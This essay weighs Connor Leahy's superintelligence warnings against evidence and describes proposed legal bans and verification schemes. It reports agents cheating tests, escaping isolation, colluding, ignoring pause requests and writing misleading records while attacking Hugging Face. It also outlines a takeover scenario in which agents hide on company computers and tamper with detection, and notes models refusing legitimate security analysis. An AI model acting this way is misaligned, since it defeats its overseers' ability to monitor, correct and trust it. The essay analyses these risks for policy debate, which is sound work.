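Leahy told Everlast AI that researchers know many recipes for training better AI but almost nothing about how the finished system solves problems. He compares this to neuroscience, where a scientist observing a living brain may be able to tell that a person is about to move an arm but can't read a thought. His interviewer pointed out that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagrees and says thousands of engineers know exactly how the systems work. Engineers know what arithmetic a network performs and how training adjusts it. They mostly can't explain why billions of those calculations produce a good poem or a false answer, which is the kind of understanding that would help with control.

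Leahy credited Amodei with the 3% figure in both interviews, and told Democracy Now! that Amodei had said it "recently". Leahy didn't say where or when, so the number is second-hand. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a developer who understood 30% of a model could still miss a bad goal in the rest.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since provided firmer evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the Anthropic team studying what happens inside models is moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider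 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This largely supports Leahy, since one of the best-equipped teams in the field has postponed the full explanation he says is missing. But he overstated his case when he told the German channel that technology for reading a model's thoughts doesn't exist and is very far away, because partial versions are already in use.

Leahy's claim that people can't control what they don't understand is less certain. His example is that engineers can calculate how much steel a bridge needs to withstand a given wind, but nobody can do anything similar for AI. Yet doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain, because experience had shown them what it did. Developers could likewise rely on testing. Unlike a drug, though, a superintelligence might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Its failure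 might also stop people from shutting it down, whereas doctors can still withdraw a drug after a patient reacts badly. Ignorance is therefore a bigger problem with a superintelligence than with today's models, whose failures people can still survive and correct.

### What training produces

Leahy said researchers have known since the 1980s that reinforcement learning makes systems "extremely sociopathic", but this is poor history. The field's best-known programs of that decade learned tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, which left little room for sociopathic behavior. Researchers have since documented reward hacking many times. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a decade-old example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

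"Sociopathic" is a fair metaphor in one respect, because training of this kind gives no weight to anything the score leaves out, which can include other people's property. But Leahy's claim that these systems care only about achieving the reward doesn't fit the evidence from July 2026. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join an attack that would have helped them cheat, and called it unethical in their written reasoning. Modern models learn from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and some of the moral restraint in that writing evidently survives.

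There are now some measurements of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan (December 2026), a security start-up, ran leading models through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

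The worst rate is almost 80 times the best, and two models from the same company differ nearly eightfold. Modern training therefore doesn't have to produce cheating on this scale, and developers can do a lot to reduce it. But none of these models avoided cheating entirely, and companies now run agents in very large numbers. At the best model's rate, about ten out of 1,200 agents would cheat. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The figures support Leahy's premise that training is unreliable, but not his stronger claim that developers don't know how to stop such behaviour.

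### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep each agent in an isolated environment, without access to the internet or other agents, but agents got out, contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part.

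Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate escapes. But the investigators found that 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

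The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to get the answers, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Cotra says most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their results.

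The dates below come from OpenAI and from the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI begins a security response after agents overload an internal service, then repairs it and resumes testing |
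| 9 to 13 July | Agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI system it can't identify |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about a week. OpenAI's alert came ten days after the attack began and 68 days after the first message. The people who led the response in July were not the staff who had seen warning signs in late May, and they didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account of missed signals.

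Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти OpenAI випробовували захист Hugging Face за два місяці до зламу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters findings, puts the number of accounts at two and says there is no evidence that this activity led to the July breach.

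As far as is known, the attack did little damage. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders had gained unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customer's data. OpenAI later said its agents had entered four accounts on four services. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noticed that the agent only simulated its destructive cloud commands.

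Leahy described the incident to Democracy Now! on 20 August, six days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. He said a swarm of AI systems had collaborated "over multiple months without human detection" to plot an escape and "do who knows what". He was right that many agents were involved and that no person had directed them, and he acknowledged that the damage was very small. But some OpenAI staff had detected part of the activity in May. OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the agents' first means of communication, and the group that attacked Hugging Face formed afterwards, so it had existed for only a few days. His account is most misleading about the motive, because the agents left long written records of trying to pass a test.

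The early reassurances were misleading too. OpenAI said in July that its models had not acted with malicious intent, and Forlini concluded that the AI had not known it was hacking. But in the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". A second agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm an outside company, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

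Several academics blame OpenAI more than the AI. In an AIhub discussion (2026), Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the company to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash, then blames the dog for biting a child. OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later gave models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

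Leahy said developers don't know how to stop AI from doing such things. In this case, OpenAI had measures that would probably have helped but didn't use them. That is only partly reassuring, because control then depends on a company applying its safeguards every time, even to experiments it doesn't expect to matter. Axios reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

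Monitoring what agents write also has a weakness, because the records can be misleading. Cotra says about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained entries in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. These were small, fairly obvious attempts to deceive the automatic scorer, but people rely on the same records. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

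### Copies and competition

Software is easy to copy, and agents working together in July showed some of what many copies can do. They divided up work and asked one another for help. Cotra was surprised that some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so adding more of them did not automatically improve the results.

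By Leahy's strict definition, a superintelligence outperforms groups of people at every task. It would outcompete them almost by definition, but people might still keep their power over it. When Everlast AI told him that new technology has always created new jobs, he answered that nobody hires a chimpanzee. Machines in the industrial revolution took over some kinds of work and made human intelligence more valuable for the rest. If AI is also better at the intelligent work, he sees no work left for people to move into.

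The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out an important difference, because people would start out owning the computers and running the governments, whereas chimpanzees never owned the land people wanted or wrote human laws. Economists would add that it can pay to employ a less capable worker when the more capable one has better things to do. Leahy's partial answer is that people need food, space and energy, and AI might put the same resources to more profitable use, so a person's wage might not cover the cost of living.

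People who owned the machines could live on the proceeds, or governments could tax them to pay everyone an income. Leahy doubts that a government could tax a superintelligence it cannot arrest. His economic argument therefore depends on the military one, for which there is much less evidence. AI agents have broken into a professionally run company's computers, but defeating a state, which has soldiers, factories and its own AI, would be much harder. A superintelligence might need years to build an industrial base. It could gain power sooner if governments and armies handed decisions to AI for fear of falling behind rivals that already had.

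### Switching it off

Leahy responds to the question "why not just pull the plug?" by asking how anyone would pull the plug on Google. The company runs on many servers in many places. If he tried to shut it down, its lawyers would sue him and its guards would keep him out of the building. He expects the owners of a superintelligence to protect it in the same way because it would make them a lot of money. Meanwhile, he expects the system to copy itself around the world.

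A private citizen can't close Google, but a government could order it to stop, seize its data centres and arrest managers who refused. The White House's withdrawal of Fable was a milder example. Companies can also stop their own models. After the July incident, OpenAI halted the tests and locked away the research model. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said the incident doesn't prove that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, has arrived. He said that would also involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and neither happened. The models were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

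Companies may still be reluctant to switch a system off. Leahy's interviewer mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried to retire in August 2025. Users who had become attached to it protested, and OpenAI briefly reversed its decision. Leahy doesn't think the model was acting strategically. But customers delayed the retirement of an outdated chatbot, so a government would face much stronger resistance to switching off a system that hospitals and banks relied on.

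Copies outside the company would be harder to deal with. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University told AIhub that some old computer viruses are probably still on the internet, and that AI could create programs that persist in the same way. He added that, unlike those viruses, an agent for now usually has to contact a large language model running elsewhere, so the company that runs the model can cut it off. To do this reliably, companies would need a secure way to identify every agent, which they don't have.

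The largest models also need a lot of specialised hardware, which makes them difficult to run in secret, but this protection will weaken as the hardware requirement falls. A model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 31 in five years if the requirement halved every year, which is roughly the trend in the DeepMind paper that Leahy's interviewer cited.

Cotra describes a different way the off switch could fail, in which nobody tries to use it. Agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. The staff, who don't know about it, keep supplying chips and training better models, which the agents draw into the operation. The company gives AI more and more of its work, until the hidden group controls the development of future models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models too.

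Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That distance can't be measured, and the company would have to miss many more signs in the scenario's later stages. But the scenario does show why being able to shut models down may not be enough. OpenAI could shut down its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, but it took more than two months to find out, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

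Leahy's premise is therefore too strong for a superintelligence that hasn't spread yet. People could probably stop it if they noticed the danger and agreed to act. The premise becomes much more plausible once copies are running in many places, or once people can no longer tell what the system is doing.

### Would a wise AI be benign?

Leahy's German interviewer raised an objection that he attributed to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to this objection, a superintelligence would be wise, would have no reason to wipe out people, and would probably be more interested in the rest of the universe. People, after all, don't kill ants out of malice. Leahy agreed about the malice, but said that people who want to build a car park don't let the ants stop them. He added that humans have nuclear weapons, so an AI might see them as more of a threat than ants.

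The objection assumes that intelligence brings good values with it. But skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. A chess program can play brilliantly without taking its opponent's enjoyment into account. A better version is that language models may pick up human values because they learn from human writing. The agents that refused to take part in July are modest evidence for this, but the agent that recognised the harm still obeyed a stranger's "GO", which suggests that knowing what is right may not be enough to make an agent do it.

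Leahy is also too confident in the opposite direction. He told Everlast AI that AI has no emotions and doesn't love people, and he treated a friend's belief that Anthropic's Claude is good as a form of AI psychosis. Yet he says researchers know almost nothing about what happens inside these systems. If so, nobody can be sure that a future AI would be indifferent to people. Researchers' ignorance does mean that nobody can guarantee good values, which is reason enough for great caution, but it isn't evidence that bad values are likely.

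He has another reply that doesn't depend on the AI's values. A kind dictator is still a dictator, and the people under one have no remedy if the kindness ends. By this standard, people would have lost control even under a benevolent superintelligence.

### Good behaviour so far

Most AI agents do nothing alarming in most of their work, and the best result in Gray Swan's tests suggests that developers can make bad behaviour rare. Even in July, about 500 of the 1,200 agents that communicated without permission did not join the attack.

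A low average is less reassuring when one agent can influence many others. The unauthorised communication often began when a single agent left a note for itself, which others found and answered. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, so the model learned bad habits as it became more capable.

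Present models are also too weak to take over if they tried, so their record can't show how they would behave if they expected to succeed. Developers will have to judge a superintelligence partly by the behaviour of weaker systems, and if they wrongly predict that it won't try to take over, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Still, if models continue to behave well as they are given longer tasks and more freedom, that should gradually reduce the concern.

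### AIs that check one another

Another hope is that several superintelligences would keep each other in check, as rival states or companies do. Leahy thinks a person who can't control one superintelligence gains nothing by having another, because "it will also shoot you in the back". If the systems fought or traded among themselves, they might leave people with very little.

The July incident offers some support for his pessimism. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, but agents from two different models formed a group and helped each other even when their own tasks didn't benefit. Other agents resisted, but too few to prevent the attack. One rejected another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

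Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models, then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had tried Anthropic's models first, but Forlini reports that they refused much of the work because of their safety rules.

Automated checks can help, especially when the checking model comes from a different company and is used by people who know what to look for. But at least one system still has to be trustworthy, because two badly aligned superintelligences could agree to share power between themselves, and people might not be able to tell whether the checking model was still on their side.

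### Alignment research and the time available

Leahy told Everlast AI that safety was making "zero progress" and that controlling superintelligence might take the best scientists 50 years. The first claim is wrong. AI agents have found ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, and the lowest cheating rate in December belonged to a model from OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. The tests were different, so the two results don't directly measure an improvement. But OpenAI has responded sensibly to the faults it found. Since July it has paused some training and tightened its rules, and it is now teaching models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

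Nobody knows enough to support an estimate of five years or 50. Most progress so far concerns faults that people can recognise and measure. A superintelligence might produce research or military plans that no person could evaluate, so its developers would have to trust other AI systems to check the work. The poor results on *TASTE*, where models had to choose between safety proposals, suggest that AI is not yet a good judge of which research would help.

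Whether humans could keep control therefore depends largely on how fast AI improves itself. If each generation takes a year to develop, researchers can study its faults and correct them in the next. If AI develops several generations in a few months, developers may already be using a newer one before anyone understands what went wrong with the last. Leahy is confident that control would fail mostly because he expects the faster case.

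Paul Christiano's estimates suggest that losing control is a serious danger, but not the certainty that Leahy describes. In November, he put the chance of superintelligence in the following year at about one in three, and the chance of an AI takeover at significantly above 10%, assuming development at full speed. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply at least a three in ten chance that one arriving that year would take over before the year ended.

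## Could a ban on superintelligence be written and enforced?

Leahy wants governments to make it a crime to build a superintelligence or try to build one. ControlAI has drafted such a law for Britain with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI calls the law a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, but this one shows in some detail what a ban might look like.

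Leahy thinks a ban on selling superintelligence would come too late, because a company could still run one on a private server. The bill therefore makes development itself an offence. British law already treats nuclear weapons this way. Anyone who helps develop one without the government's permission can go to prison for life, whether or not the weapon works.

### The legal definition

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It is unclear from the wording whether a system must be able to do this to all four or only one.

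The definition is based on what a system can do and doesn't require it to act on its own. An earlier amendment to a cybersecurity bill, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could threaten national security autonomously. Without that condition, a hacking tool directed by people might count as a superintelligence if it could disable enough of the government's networks.

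*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill by Sanders and Casar, has a much broader definition. It includes any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. On the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The American bill could therefore ban a product already on sale, while the British definition probably wouldn't apply until much later.

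### Forbidding the steps that come first

Waiting to ban an AI until it could defeat the army would be unsafe, so ControlAI's bill regulates three kinds of "precursor".

| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, why |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against material improvements, and deliberately seeking one is a crime |
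| Accelerants | AI research that AI carries out largely on its own | Pursuing it is a crime |

The ban on automated AI research targets the process behind Leahy's 2027 date. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher would almost certainly be illegal if the company pursued it in Britain. AI could still help with research if a person approved its aims and methods before each important stage. Some of the work Claude now leads at Anthropic might meet this condition. But staff could be breaking the law if they gave Claude a broad instruction and checked only the result.

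A company could also commit an offence without meaning to build a superintelligence, if it recklessly ignored a substantial risk of doing so. It could not defend a deliberate attempt by arguing that it had hoped to cure diseases or had followed its own safety policy. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would order the destruction of the model and any hardware used in the offence. The ban would also bind the British government, including the army.

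The rules on skills are the hardest part to apply. The bill counts an improvement as "material" if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in ability, but experts could easily disagree about that. A model that gets better at finding software flaws for owners to repair also gets better at finding flaws to attack. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) favours a treaty to stop superintelligence, but acknowledges that it is generally difficult to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

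General models tend to improve at many things at once. A company training a better model for office work might also make it better at hacking, and the bill would then presume there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had acted unreasonably, but cautious lawyers might advise it not to train the model. Leahy says a ban would leave most AI alone. This is probably true of specialised systems such as AlphaFold, but doubtful for the next general model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

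Supporters of a ban accept some of this breadth on purpose. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Countries that signed the treaty would agree not to permit work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance would produce it. If the threshold is that uncertain, a narrow ban could fail without anyone noticing. A broad ban is safer but has greater drawbacks, which politicians would have to justify openly.

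Britain also can't stop work in other countries. The bill would probably cover a London team at Google DeepMind that designed a model for training in America, because a substantial part of the technical work would take place in Britain. If the team moved to California, the bill would no longer cover it. ControlAI would address this by requiring the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from different countries at least twice a year.

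### What inspectors could see

In Britain, inspectors could enter the business premises of regulated companies, or of anyone the Home Secretary reasonably suspected of an offence. They could copy records, run their own tests on an AI system, and forbid the company to watch or record those tests. This is sensible, because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

Countries would check each other's compliance mainly by monitoring computing hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track the chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting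 data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, the chips could contain technology that reports their location, but this would require more complicated hardware.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand advanced AI chips, with their servers and cooling, use well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and investigators can look for power lines and trace chip purchases. Daniel Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast). It expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

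Ordinary computers could become a loophole, because the graphics chips people use for games can also train AI. For now, someone would have to collect an enormous number of them to compete with a large data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* accepts that this could change if production grew quickly. One actor might then obtain, unnoticed, as much computing power as 5 to 10% of all consumer hardware in 2026. If production approached twice its present level, Kokotajlo's group would want governments to limit sales or manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

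### What inspectors would miss

Better algorithms make a limit on computing power less effective. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and an AI chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A run at the limit would take 1,000 chips about 29 days. If training efficiency tripled every year, then three years later developers could get the same result in the same time with 37 chips, which would fit in an ordinary room where satellites would not find them.

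The limit would therefore have to fall over time, or the treaty would have to slow research into better algorithms. Restrictions on research are much harder to check, because a researcher can have an idea at home, test a small version on a few chips, and send the result abroad in seconds. A treaty would probably slow this work by closing large research teams and denying researchers the computing power for big experiments, but it couldn't stop the work completely.

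It would also be difficult to find out how much of a company's research was done by AI. An agent that writes code for a customer and an agent that designs the next model may run on the same chips in the same building. Inspectors could read records of the agents' work, but even OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors would find this harder, especially if the company was trying to hide something.

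*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, identifies two more general difficulties. Inspectors who see enough to check a country's claims may also see its secrets, so governments will want to show them less. It is also much easier for a country to prove what is happening in a declared data centre than to prove that it has no secret one. The report still concludes that verification might work, partly because inspectors can combine several methods.

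Employees may be the best source of information about hidden research. ControlAI's bill would give whistleblowers an anonymous way to report offences and protect them from prosecution if they acted in good faith. These protections would be most useful against a company, where hundreds of people might know about an illegal project. They would be less useful against a government, which could choose a small, loyal team and threaten anyone who talked.

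### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Leahy's comparison with nuclear weapons works best as an argument for making attempts to build superintelligence illegal. Police can arrest people who are building a bomb before it explodes, and it would make little sense to wait until a superintelligence exists either. The comparison fits governments less well, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons, while Leahy wants nobody to have superintelligence.

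The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to Leahy's proposal, because it bans a whole class of weapons for every country that joins. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Leahy does insist on verification, but the effectiveness of a total ban would still depend on how good the inspections were.

Nuclear inspectors can use instruments to distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. AI has no equivalent measurement. Advanced chips are the nearest thing to enriched uranium, because very few factories can make them, but a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and train a dangerous model on the same day.

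Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen AI model can be copied, and the thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Better algorithms also make old chips more useful each year, whereas uranium doesn't become steadily easier to turn into a weapon. An AI agreement would therefore need frequent revision, while a nuclear agreement can keep similar rules for decades.

Money also makes agreement harder, because companies expect advanced AI to earn them trillions of dollars, whereas nuclear weapons earn nothing for the countries that own them. Leahy told Everlast AI that Anthropic's valuation makes sense only if AI replaces workers altogether. If investors believe this, they have a strong reason to fight a ban, since it would destroy much of what they have paid for.

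The comparison with nuclear weapons understates the case for a treaty in one respect. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them by accident, whereas he thinks superintelligent AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under present conditions. A president might also be able to use a superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. Each country therefore has reasons to restrain itself even if its rivals don't. These reasons only help if its leaders believe they could lose control, because a leader who expects to keep control will see superintelligence as the most powerful weapon ever made.

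### Who would gain from a ban?

The interviewer at Everlast AI suggested that regulation would concentrate power in a few AI companies, since they would carry on anyway and everyone else would lose access. Leahy agreed that this was a huge problem. He compared companies that write their own rules to a player who also referees the match, and said democratic governments must referee instead. But he admitted that Western democracies were too weak for the job and should have spent the last 50 years becoming stronger. He was unsure whether they should nationalise the companies.

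Leahy was firm that giving everyone a superintelligence would not help, just as giving every citizen an atomic bomb wouldn't make anyone safer. He was more open to wide access to AI like ChatGPT. He said that releasing an open model gives people all of its advantages and all of its disadvantages, so it is a bad idea if the disadvantages are greater.

This is a reasonable answer about superintelligence, but a ban could still protect today's leading companies, because they would keep their existing models and new competitors would find it harder to overtake them. ControlAI's bill would also give the Home Secretary a great deal of power. The minister could order a company to stop using a system that seemed to be approaching a dangerous level of skill, even if the company had broken no law. Each order could last up to six months, and renewing it would require only a review and a statement to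 Parliament. An independent court or regulator might judge such cases better, particularly if the government was a customer of a rival company.

### Would China cheat?

Leahy told the German channel that America must verify that China isn't building superintelligence, and that Europe must verify that America isn't. He admitted that this is very hard to imagine in the current political climate, but said there was no choice. When the interviewer mentioned reports that an American lobby group was paying influencers about $5,000 a video to spread fear of China, Leahy replied that the industry spreads confusion to gain time. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether China would keep an agreement.

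Kokotajlo has a better argument. He thinks Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He also expects a secret project with smuggled chips to progress more slowly than the legal projects that continue in the open under his plan.

The second point applies less to Leahy's ban, because a secret project would have no legal ones to compete with. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips might be far behind companies that could openly use millions, but if those companies had stopped, it could gradually take the lead. A complete ban would therefore need stricter inspections than a slowdown, for as long as it lasted.

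### What a ban would cost

As a teenager, Leahy wanted to build AI that would cure every disease. He told Everlast AI that he changed his mind when he realised that anything capable of curing cancer would also be very dangerous and that he didn't know how anyone would control it. Others may still think the risk is worth taking. If a safe superintelligence could cure cancer 20 years sooner, many more people would die of cancer under a 20-year ban, and Leahy's comparison with people who oppose bombs but like electricity doesn't account for those deaths.

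The loss would be smaller than it first appears, because people are far from making full use of today's AI. Kokotajlo's group thinks even if AI stopped improving today, its spread over the next 20 years would change the world about as much as the internet did. Scientists could also keep developing specialised medical systems. The choice depends mainly on how likely disaster is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably accept it for faster cures, while someone who puts it at 30% almost certainly shouldn't.

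A pause would also leave existing AI in use, and it would keep getting cheaper to run. Leahy thinks that might be enough to cause disaster. ControlAI's emergency orders could shut down a dangerous model on a company's servers, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. A ban would still help, because security teams wouldn't have to defend against stronger AI every few months.

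The British bill has a larger gap in how it treats the supply of chips. It would require suppliers to monitor computing power, but would set no general limit on how much anyone may build. If a worldwide ban collapsed after ten years, companies could resume work on superintelligence with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

### Slowing down until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project published an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they describe as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays it until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, calls a joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of the plan. Each country would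 regulate its own companies and let the other countries check that it does.

Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez four principles for the agreement:

1. Gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion, while allowing AI to improve at a steadier pace.
2. Make AI companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research.
3. Let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on the best AI.
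4. Keep the agreement reversible by destroying the new data centres if it collapses.

The last principle deals with the gap in ControlAI's bill. Kokotajlo estimates that by the time an agreement failed, the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the agreement began. Without a way to remove the new chips, a broken agreement could lead to a much faster and more dangerous race than the one it interrupted.

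In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers' conversations would stay private. Outside scientists could check a company's safety work and look for attempts to make a model secretly loyal to its owner. But publication would also spread better algorithms to anyone who wanted them, including people with modest hardware who don't intend to obey the rules. The plan is meant to limit this by steering companies towards bigger training runs, which are easier to detect, and away from cleverer methods.

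Life under Plan A wouldn't feel slow either. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI that beats the best human experts but isn't yet superintelligent. By then the world economy is growing so fast that governments have to limit it to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend", a payment from the proceeds of AI. The pause gives researchers several years to use these AI systems to work on alignment, and it can continue indefinitely if that work doesn't succeed.

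| | ControlAI's ban | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Illegal, though Leahy would reconsider if scientists learned to control it | Delayed until 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Research by AI | Illegal if AI works largely on its own | Allowed, but without an intelligence explosion |
| AI that beats the best experts | Probably illegal, because it would have the listed skills | Allowed from the mid-2030s |
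| Company research | Open to inspectors, who keep it confidential | Published |

Plan A is easier to reconcile with economic growth, but it carries a risk that Leahy rejects. Anyone running millions of expert-level AIs would already be close to having a superintelligence, and might need only a short period of secret work to build one. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries adopt the plan, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Leahy used the same comparison to argue against building superintelligence at all. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

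The plan has weaknesses as an agreement too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's use of computing power but not how they would make decisions. If American inspectors thought a new Chinese model was too capable and their Chinese counterparts disagreed, someone would have to settle the dispute, and better monitoring would not do that. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private companies would still own the technology by then, because a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take them over.

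Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20%. ControlAI's leaders give similar odds for their own proposed ban. These are guesses by people who want the plans to succeed, so the true odds could well be lower.

Both plans also need more time than Leahy's forecast allows. In the Plan A scenario, little of importance happens before the 2028 presidential election, and the verification system isn't ready until 2030. If fast self-improvement begins by the end of 2027, the system would be at least two years too late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he partly regretted making everything wait for a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, and that doing so would also make China more likely to agree.

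That is close to ControlAI's strategy of passing national laws and then seeking a treaty. As an early step, Kokotajlo suggests limiting research computing. A company might have to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Inspectors could begin counting chips while diplomats were still negotiating the other terms.

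## How have companies, governments and the public responded?

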